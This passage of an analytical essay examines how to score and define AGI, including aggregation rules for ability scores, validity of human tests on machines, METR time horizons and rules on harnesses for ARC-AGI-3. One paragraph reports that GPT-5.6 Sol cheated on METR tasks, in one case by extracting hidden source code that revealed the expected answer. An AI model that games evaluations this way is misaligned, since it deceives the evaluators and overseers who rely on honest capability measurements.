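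Fourati thinks both answers are misleading, since the average hides a severe weakness and the minimum hides all progress elsewhere. His coherence-adjusted score is the mean of M(*p*) over all exponents from −1 to 1, combining lenient rules with strict ones. Using the first version of the scores, with the 58% total, he got 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The same calculation on the revised row gives about 23%.

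His calculation replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formulas working. The geometric mean, which he reports as 16%, depends heavily on this arbitrary choice, so it has no meaning of its own. On the revised row it is 15%, but it would be 31% if zeros were replaced with one thousandth and 8% if they were replaced with one billionth. The coherence-adjusted score is more robust and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

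The adjusted score depends mostly on whether a system scores zero in any area. Fourati raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% and left its other scores unchanged. The revised row of the table shows the result under each rule.

| Rule | GPT-5 as published | With 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% |
| Coherence-adjusted score | about 23% | about 54% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
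| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

Three extra points raise the average by three points but more than double the adjusted score. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a system that is perfect at nine abilities but has no memory storage. It would average 90% but get an adjusted score of only about 38%.

Fourati argues that a zero in one ability should count heavily against the overall score, because human abilities depend on one another and psychologists associate extreme imbalance with impairment, not high intelligence. This is persuasive for memory, since an assistant that forgets every correction overnight will repeat its mistakes however well it reasons. But the argument doesn't hold for every ability on the list. A blind historian would score very low on visual processing, and a deaf one on auditory processing, yet both obviously have general intelligence, and either could be better at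 her job than most sighted and hearing people. A rule that gives them an overall score near zero is flawed. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that a machine may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently.

Fourati also observes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, are closer to his own score for the model than to the average. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the puzzles. The match is weak support for Fourati's score because Chollet designs his puzzles to be hard for computers, and the low percentages partly reflect that choice. An easier set would have matched a higher score equally well.

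The result of every strict rule also depends on how the abilities are divided up. Storing memories and retrieving them are separate items on the list. If we merged them into a single ability called long-term memory, GPT-5 would score 20% on it, the average of 0 and 40%. The nine resulting abilities would have an average of 61%, a minimum of 20% and a geometric mean of 54%. The geometric mean would therefore rise from 0 to 54% with no change in the system.

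Splitting the abilities further has the opposite effect. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's score on each ability from its narrower components, using a weighted geometric mean. Reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, and auditory processing from 60% to about 1%. He takes this as a sign that the published scores are inflated. But many of those components are single pass-fail tests, where a near miss scores zero. Multiplying such scores produces very low numbers for almost any system that isn't close to perfect, so the drops are weak evidence of how bad the weaknesses are.

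Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI at 100%, and the choice of rule does not affect when a system reaches that score. The average, the minimum, the geometric mean and the coherence-adjusted score all reach 100% at the same moment, when every one of the ten ability scores does. The rule does affect how close a system appears to be before then, and therefore any date extrapolated from the score. It affects whether a system counts as AGI only if people start to use the term at a lower total. At a threshold of 95%, for instance, a system that scored 50% on one ability and 100% on the other nine would qualify under the average but not under the minimum, which requires at least 95% on every ability.

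### Whether equal weights can be defended

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally for two reasons. First, equal weighting rewards breadth, which is what "general" means. Second, they prefer to stay what they call agnostic about which abilities matter most. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight, but the correlation may not hold for AI systems. They add that other weightings could be reasonable.

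This is a fair defence of a convention, but equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on the same division into abilities that caused problems for the minimum. Three of the ten items concern some kind of memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. The weights within items differ, and some of the differences are hard to explain by agnosticism. Calculus is worth two points, while planning, adapting to a changed rule and drawing circles with a mouse are worth one each.

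MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions, has an extreme version of this problem. It has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025, *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*). A plain average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, although nobody has argued that law is a better sign of intelligence. Weighting ten items at 10% each is at least a deliberate choice.

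If each ability could have any weight from 5% to 15%, with the weights adding up to 100%, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%. So "about half" is a reasonable summary of the published results, but the difference between 57% and 62% means very little. The weights matter less as the ability scores become more even. At a total of 100%, neither the weights nor the aggregation rule matters, because every ability score is then 100%.

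Someone with a particular use in mind can do better than equal weights. An employer who wants a system to handle insurance claims needs it to remember the firm's rules from one week to the next, but not to judge which of two musical notes is higher, so she would be right to give memory a large weight and music none. Her score would then measure suitability for a job, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose not to do.

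### Profiles and minimum standards

Another way out is to refuse to combine the scores, as Burnell and colleagues do with their ten faculties. They draw on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as on the statistics of mental tests, and their list is different. Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
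- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The differences between the two lists could change how capable a system appears. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 gets 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The DeepMind list covers these under perception, generation, memory and other headings, but treats attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. A system that knows a great deal but misjudges how much it knows would probably do worse on the DeepMind list than in *A Definition of AGI*.

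The two papers also treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total, as CHC theory suggests. Burnell and colleagues want testers to record speed for every faculty but do not count it as a faculty itself, because a machine's speed depends on its hardware and network connection as well as on how it thinks. That seems the better choice for machines, since a faster chip would raise a system's speed score without making it better at solving problems.

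They also disagree about whether it matters how a system gets its results. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and they regard workarounds as hiding missing abilities. The DeepMind researchers ask only what a system can accomplish. For memory, they ask how much information it can keep track of, how accurately and for how long. They avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores because those are mechanisms of the human brain. Under this approach, a system with a built-in notebook that worked perfectly could earn full marks for memory.

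The DeepMind result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. This avoids weights between faculties, but someone must still weight and combine the many tests within each faculty, such as memory, into one score. Burnell and colleagues mention a simple aggregate and a more sophisticated method, item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Percentiles also don't show the size of a difference in scores. Where people's scores are close together, a tiny improvement can move a system from the 40th percentile to the 60th, and where a system is far better than everyone, the percentile doesn't show by how much.

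The DeepMind paper's profiles are only illustrations so far, drawn for three hypothetical systems. DeepMind's researchers say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics to build these tests. *A Definition of AGI* has the advantage of being usable now.

Getting a yes or no from a profile takes an added rule, and the natural one is to require a minimum score in every area. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) formalizes this rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, planning and tool use. Each family contains several batteries, which are collections of tasks with a scoring rule, and a system's score for the family is its lowest score on any of them. To reach a given level, a system must meet a threshold in every family and still meet it after small changes to the tests.

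Suppose a system scores 90%, 85% and 40% on three batteries of reasoning tests, and the threshold is 50%. Its reasoning score is the lowest of the three, 40%, so it fails, however well it does in planning or tool use. This prevents a developer from offsetting a weakness with a strength or reporting only the most flattering benchmark. However, adding a battery can lower a family's score but never raise it, so a good system can fail because of one badly written battery. Chojecki leaves the thresholds as symbols in a formula, without proposing values, and tests no systems. His top level, labelled "AGI", requires sustained self-improvement across many batteries, so it isn't a human standard.

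Counting how many of the ten abilities reach a given threshold in the published scores gives a better picture of progress than the minimum score does. The minimum was 0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but GPT-4 reached 30% on five abilities and GPT-5 on nine. At a threshold of 50% the count rose from two to five, and at 90% from none to three. These counts reflect GPT-5's gains, which came on seven of the ten abilities, and also show that it was still below 90% on most of them.

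Requiring a system to pass every test makes errors in the tests more serious. If each of ten tests has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a system that deserves to pass, and the errors are independent, the system will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Allowing retakes would help, but would also let through some systems that deserve to fail. A sensible rule would probably set a fairly low minimum score for every ability whose absence severely limits a system, especially memory, and let strengths compensate for weaknesses above that minimum. It would be more lenient about sight and hearing, so that the blind historian could pass.

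### Whether human tests measure the same ability in a machine

All of these rules assume that the tests measure the abilities they are meant to measure. We can trust a memory test for people because psychologists have checked it on many of them and found that the scores agree with other tests and with how those people do in life. Those findings may not hold for machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the use of human tests by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence and that CHC theory is the best-supported account of how that intelligence is organised. Testing many narrow abilities should also make a missing ability easier to detect than testing large, general tasks would. They cite studies in which a variety of AI capabilities correlated strongly with the computing power used in training, which suggests that machine abilities may rise together somewhat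 as human ones do. Psychologists treat Raven's matrices as a good indicator of general intelligence in people, but Hendrycks and colleagues use them only as a direct measure of finding patterns.

Sühr and colleagues think the whole practice is a mistake. Their analogy is a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but it isn't a pulse, and if it shows zero the robot isn't dead. A psychological test is an instrument that somebody has calibrated on a particular population, and they note that even among people one wouldn't give the SAT, an exam for older teenagers, to young children. (Olawale Salaudeen is a co-author of both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*.)

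The technical name for what they demand is measurement invariance. In a simple model, the score *X* on a question depends on the hidden ability *ξ*:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *α* sets the general level of scores on that question, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and *ε* is random noise. A test is invariant between people and machines if a person and a machine with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score. If *λ* is large for people and close to zero for machines, we can learn almost nothing about a machine's ability from its score on the question, and it would be a coincidence if a person and a machine scored the same.

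Researchers have found clear failures of this kind in questionnaires. Many include pairs of opposed statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but language models often agree with both. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological instruments, in which habits of answering, rather than the content of the questions, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses, compared with 9% to 16% in people. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), earlier researchers gave a standard personality test to three models and could not find the five traits that organise human answers, even where the models' answers looked internally consistent. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests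 Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views. They found that the scores also did not match what the models did in realistic tasks, and that the relation was sometimes the reverse of what was expected.

The questionnaire studies show that a human test can produce tidy scores for a machine without measuring what it measures in people, so someone has to check whether the test measures the same thing in both. The studies don't show that tests of ability fail in the same way. An algebra question has a right answer, and a model can't get it by agreeing with everything.

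There are warning signs for ability tests as well. Sühr and colleagues cite findings that models do better when the correct answer happens to be a common string of text, and that their scores can change with the order of the answers or small edits to a question. *A Definition of AGI* reports that GPT-4 scored zero on letters and words, which includes tasks like counting the letters in "tennessee", but got full marks for writing, which includes composing an essay. That combination would be very surprising in a person, because people learn letters long before they write essays. Language models take in text as chunks that are usually longer than one letter, so spelling questions are difficult for them for reasons that have little to do with literacy. A test that gives a good early sign of reading problems in children was therefore measuring something else in GPT-4.

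How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Some tests directly sample the work we want done. If a system transcribes speech in a noisy pub as accurately as a person does, we don't need a theory of its hidden abilities to know it can do that task. The zero for memory storage is a similar finding. A system that cannot recall a customer's new address the next day has a serious limitation, whatever "memory" means for a machine. Other tests, such as Raven's matrices and reaction times, are useful only as signs of something broader. In people, the results predict how someone will do on other tasks, but they may not do so for machines.

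The criticism is therefore strongest against the inference that a system with a high total can cope with whatever a well-educated adult can. Researchers could test this inference by giving the same battery to many different systems, seeing whether the scores group together as they do in people, and then checking whether those scores predict how well each system does real work that was not in the battery. Burnell and colleagues agree that this work remains to be done, even for their own ten faculties. In the meantime, they advise anyone who plans to use a system for a particular purpose to test it on the actual job from beginning to end.

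## Consistent: how reliably, and over how long a task

Anyone who tests a system on the actual job, as Burnell and colleagues advise, still has to decide how often it must succeed. "Consistently" can mean any of three things:

- **High average:** the system succeeds on a large share of the tasks.
- **Repeatability:** it succeeds every time it attempts the same task.
- **No strange failures:** it doesn't fail at things an educated adult would get right.

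Suppose systems A and B each attempt 100 tasks and average 80%. System A always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while system B has an 80% chance of success on every task. If we require five successes in a row, A still passes on 80 tasks but B passes on only about 33, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. A has strange failures if the 20 tasks it fails include copying a phone number out of an email, but not if most graduates would fail those 20 tasks too.

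Companies have begun to publish results for repeated attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said that in a test of financial and data analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If every question were equally hard for the model, its success rate on a single attempt would be about 91%. If it always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, the rate would be 62.5%. We can't tell from the five-attempt result alone where between the two the average lies.

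An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by kind of task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

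Strange failures are the hardest to measure, because nobody can list in advance everything that an adult would get right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and not an error rate, but an employer would soon object if a new graduate did brilliant work on the wrong question every week.

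### How errors compound

Reliability matters more on long tasks, because one bad step can ruin all the others. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and it can't recover from an error, then it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
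| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a system's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% takes it from usually failing a 100-step task to usually succeeding, though the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps.

The formula gives too low a success rate for anyone who checks their work. A bookkeeper who mistypes a figure notices that the totals don't match and corrects it. If a system makes an error on 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, so it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks instead of about 37%. Such recovery seems to explain part of the recent progress. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute the gains on long tasks largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), published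 with that paper, observed that AI agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

### METR's time horizon

Real work doesn't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

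1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person affects less than an ordinary one. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
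3. It runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

P(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ]

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

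The horizon measures difficulty, and people often misread it as the time a system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

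The o3 and GPT-5 values in the table come from tdo (2025), who copied them from METR in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
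| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | expanded | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 09 min |

Measured progress can depend heavily on the success rate chosen. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. For someone who wanted an assistant that usually succeeds, there was almost no improvement. Mythos Preview then reached three hours at 80%, but METR measured it on a different set of tasks, so its result isn't strictly comparable with that of Claude Opus 4.5.

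### Why the 80% horizon is so short

In the simplest model of failure, a system has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work. Its success rate then halves with each additional *h* minutes, so P(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*). For Claude Opus 4.5, *h* is 289, which gives an 80% success rate on tasks of 0.32 × 289, or about 93 minutes. METR's value for 80% success is 27 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts 94% success on tasks of that length, so Claude Opus 4.5's 20% failure rate was roughly three times the predicted rate.

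On long tasks the discrepancy goes the other way. At a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would complete 10% of 16-hour tasks, but a logistic curve through METR's two points gives 33%. Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than it would if it depended only on time.

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for a machine. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. The model succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 was therefore much more like system A than system B.

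A small share of impossible tasks is enough to produce the gap. Suppose a system can never do 16% of tasks, whatever their length, and has a constant failure rate on the others. If its 50% horizon is 289 minutes, its 80% horizon is 27 minutes, the same as METR's value. This can't be exactly what happens, since models succeed on almost all the shortest tasks, but the example shows how a few missing skills can sharply lower the 80% horizon while hardly affecting the 50% one.

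The shape of the curve may contribute too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a slight change in a model's success rate moves its horizon by many minutes, so the difference between a 25-minute horizon and a 27-minute one means little.

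If failures were random, a user could try again and would soon succeed. With GPT-5's results, retries would help only on the third of tasks with mixed results, so even unlimited retries would not raise its success rate much above two thirds. But a user who learned which tasks it always failed could stop giving it those.

Even 80% is a low standard for most jobs. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would be too sensitive to broken tasks. If the scoring is faulty on one task in fifty, for instance, no system can get above 98%. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve is useless that far out. METR expects, but has not shown, that the trend at higher success rates will resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. Its method cannot currently test whether a system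 meets a definition of AGI that requires 99% reliability on day-long work.

### Measurements at the edge of the test

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The expanded suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had measured human times for just five of them. Estimates below 16 hours were already very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% when METR moved to the expanded suite, although the model had not changed.

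Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating. An educated adult who got the right answer this way would not have done the task, so a definition based on human performance should count these runs as failures.

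On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did badly on these. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

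A week-long horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at fields such as self-driving and computer use, and METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

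Estimates based on AI companies' internal data are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He compares it with a benchmark-based estimate 33 times as long, or nearly nine hours.

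Part of the gap exists because the two measures are based on different people. METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, while the companies estimate how long the work would take their own researchers. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave the measures about a factor of three apart, probably because real work is messier than a benchmark.

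### Defining AGI by task length

If ability depends so much on the length of the task, a definition of AGI could include the length. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed this two years before METR published its first horizons. In Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), a system is a "*t*-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. His examples include:

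| *t* | Tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, simple computer tasks |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | negotiating business deals, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | founding a startup, making scientific discoveries |
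| 1 year | basically everything |

The list stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts that can be done without an overview of the whole. He compares systems with experts for the same reason that Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. He adds a number of people, *n*, to describe superintelligence. A (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

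Ngo expected long tasks to be difficult because staying coherent over time is hard even for people, language models move further from their training data as a task goes on, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and time. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

A commenter objected that the time limit ignores what people learned beforehand. The physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because he has thought about it for years. The commenter had once spent a month or two working out how a new type of laser sensor behaved, and could then immediately list the effects of any design change. He thought summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing such a sensor were both month-long tasks, but that language models would soon manage the summary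 and never the invention. Ngo replied that he didn't expect AI to become capable of all month-long tasks at the same time, only closer together than people would otherwise think. He also doubted that AI would soon match a summary that an expert had spent a month on.

METR's results support both of them. Task length predicts success well within software, but the new judgement tasks show how much the kind of work matters. Another commenter, who shared Chollet's concern about skill without learning, pointed out that learning a profession takes more than a year and doesn't divide neatly into parts.

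A system with a METR horizon of 16 hours isn't necessarily a 16-hour AGI. Ngo requires a 16-hour AGI to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, while METR's figure requires a system to succeed half the time on software tasks. Ngo's definition also leaves reliability vague, because "beats" could refer to the average result, the typical result or the best of several attempts. But it includes a task length, which the standard of an educated young adult lacks. Such a person could pass an hour-long exam or spend a month organising a conference, and the standard doesn't specify which kind of task counts. METR's own working definition, which includes months-long projects, is unusual in specifying how long the work must be.

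### How reliable people are

Skilled people fail METR's tasks too. METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, and it had to estimate the length of some tasks because nobody completed them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task is harder than its successful times suggest if half the people who try it fail. The testers were professionals attempting work in their own fields, so an educated young adult would presumably fail more often.

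A definition that requires a system always to succeed is stricter than a human standard. If graduates complete a day-long task 85% of the time, a system that completes it 90% of the time is more reliable than they are, but it does not meet the definition. The requirement becomes more unreasonable as tasks get longer. Even a very careful person who makes one uncorrected error per thousand steps will spoil about one in ten tasks of 100 steps.

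Repeated attempts are a particularly unfair test without a human score for comparison. We can't ask a person the same question five times and treat the attempts as independent, because she remembers the earlier ones. The closest equivalent is to ask five people of similar ability. If five analysts each have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, all five will be right on only 59% of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 62.5% would be slightly better than that, though it sounds mediocre.

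The ban on strange failures can also set a standard higher than human performance. People make mistakes that machines rarely do, such as skipping a line in a long table when they are tired. If a system must avoid every mistake an adult would avoid, but gets no credit for avoiding the mistakes adults make, it has to be at least as good as people in every respect and better in some.

There is still a case for counting strange failures separately, because they can be harder to catch. Offices have procedures for catching familiar human errors, and a second clerk will often notice what the first one missed. A second copy of the same model is a poor check on the first if both fail on the same third of the tasks every time. A fair rule would require the system to succeed at least as often as educated young adults on tasks of each length, and would limit strange failures according to the damage they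 do. An employer might reasonably demand more before leaving a system unsupervised, but that would be a standard for delegation, which many of her own staff might not meet.

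## Unaided: what counts as help

A success rate tells us little about a system until we know how much of the work somebody else did. Four kinds of help cause most of the disagreement:

- steering, where a person corrects or redirects the system during the task
- external tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code
- a harness that supplies memory, by storing what the system has seen and thought and giving it back later
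- preparation for the particular test, including software that people wrote with the test in mind

An educated young adult at work gets some of each kind of help, so a rule that banned all of them would set a standard that no employee meets.

### What a graduate can use at work

A machine working unaided should still be free to ask for information it couldn't work out itself, since instructions for real work are rarely complete. Suppose an employee preparing a budget for a small charity asks whether to include a grant that the donor hasn't confirmed, and her manager tells her. The budget is still her own work. But if the manager looks over her shoulder and points out that she has counted the rent twice, he has done some of her checking for her. Corrections like this are fair only if the machine and the person it is compared with both get them, and then the result shows what a worker and a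 manager can do together. Choosing between attempts is also help, because someone who runs a system five times and hands in the best result has contributed her own judgement, even if she didn't intervene during the task.

The graduate also has a spreadsheet and a search engine, so comparing her with a machine that can't search would be unfair. Taking the tools away from both is fair, but it turns the comparison into a closed-book exam. Two tools need special treatment. A system that can hire a freelancer online could pass the task to a person, and if the graduate can use an AI assistant, her score no longer shows what a person can do without AI.

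It is harder to treat people and models equally when it comes to memory. If we take away the graduate's notebook, she still remembers most of the morning. A language model starts each request with only the text that the software around it, called a harness, supplies. Without a harness, it has no record of what it did a minute ago, so a rule against notes handicaps the model far more than the graduate. The comparison is fair only if the model has some way to retain information about the task it is working on.

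Preparation for the specific test is the only help that a tester can reasonably deny to both the person and the machine. The graduate has had sixteen years of schooling, and her employer may train her for a month, but neither is the same as seeing the exam paper in advance.

### Do some aids hide a missing ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, take a stricter view of tools and memory. They object to "capability contortions", in which a strength covers a weakness. One example is using very long texts in place of memory. Another is search, which they think can hide two weaknesses. A model that looks everything up may be unable to recall reliably what it learned in training. It may also have no memory of its own experiences, such as what a customer told it last week, and they don't regard a database of facts as a substitute. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds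 for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive, so testers must switch off external tools for the memory storage and hallucination tests. They suggest that real long-term memory might take the form of a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to absorb new experiences.

One critic replied in October 2025 that no principle separates the forbidden aids from the permitted ones. Many models write out reasoning steps before they answer, which uses a strength in writing to make up for weak logic. That should count as a contortion under the paper's definition, yet the researchers tested GPT-5 in a mode that would have used such steps for some answers. The critic argued that expense can't be what separates the two kinds of aid, because training a language model is itself a very expensive workaround. The critic also objected to switching off parts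 of a system. A mind might consist of several parts that are each stupid alone, and a tester who disabled some of them would learn little about the whole.

The history of written reasoning supports the critic. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), written reasoning began as a harness that outside researchers put around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually sold it as part of a model, o1. A tester who banned harnesses would have excluded written reasoning at first, then had to count it as part of the model a few years later.

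Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a workaround can hide a gap, but a demanding test can expose the gap without banning workarounds, and their own list of tests includes a good one. A user tells the system always to use the Oxford comma. After a week's worth of other work, the user asks for some writing and doesn't mention commas. The system will fail if it searches its notes only when a request prompts it to. If a system with a notebook passes this test and all the other storage tests, it is hard to say what an employer would still find missing.

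Testing a system with its tools switched off helps developers find out what to fix. But a definition based on what the system can do at work should allow tools, just as a driving test allows glasses.

We can still draw a line, despite the critic's claim, by asking who supplied the part of the solution that was specific to the task. A model that writes out its own reasoning supplies that part itself, whereas an engineer who studies a puzzle and writes hints into the harness supplies it for the model.

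### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest measured example of how much a harness can matter. Each of its environments is a small game on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys, and in some games can also click on a cell, but must find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so prior knowledge gives little advantage.

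Ten members of the public attempted each game, without briefing or tools, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that at least two testers finished each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48%.

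A system that takes *a* actions on a level with a human baseline of *h* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only moves in the game count as actions.

At first, ARC Prize refused to use any harness for official scores. It argued that a future AGI wouldn't need people to prepare it for each new kind of task, and it had evidence that such preparation helps only on tasks it suits. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also built a "Human Intelligence Harness" with as much human insight as possible, which scores 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. A rule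 that banned only intervention during the task would allow this kind of help, because people provide it beforehand.

In July 2026, OpenAI complained that the official set-up was handicapping its models. After every move, the software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and once the record grew too long it lost the oldest moves as well. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to use compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

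Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. This rule is close to judging help by who supplied the solution, with the advantage that outsiders can check most of it.

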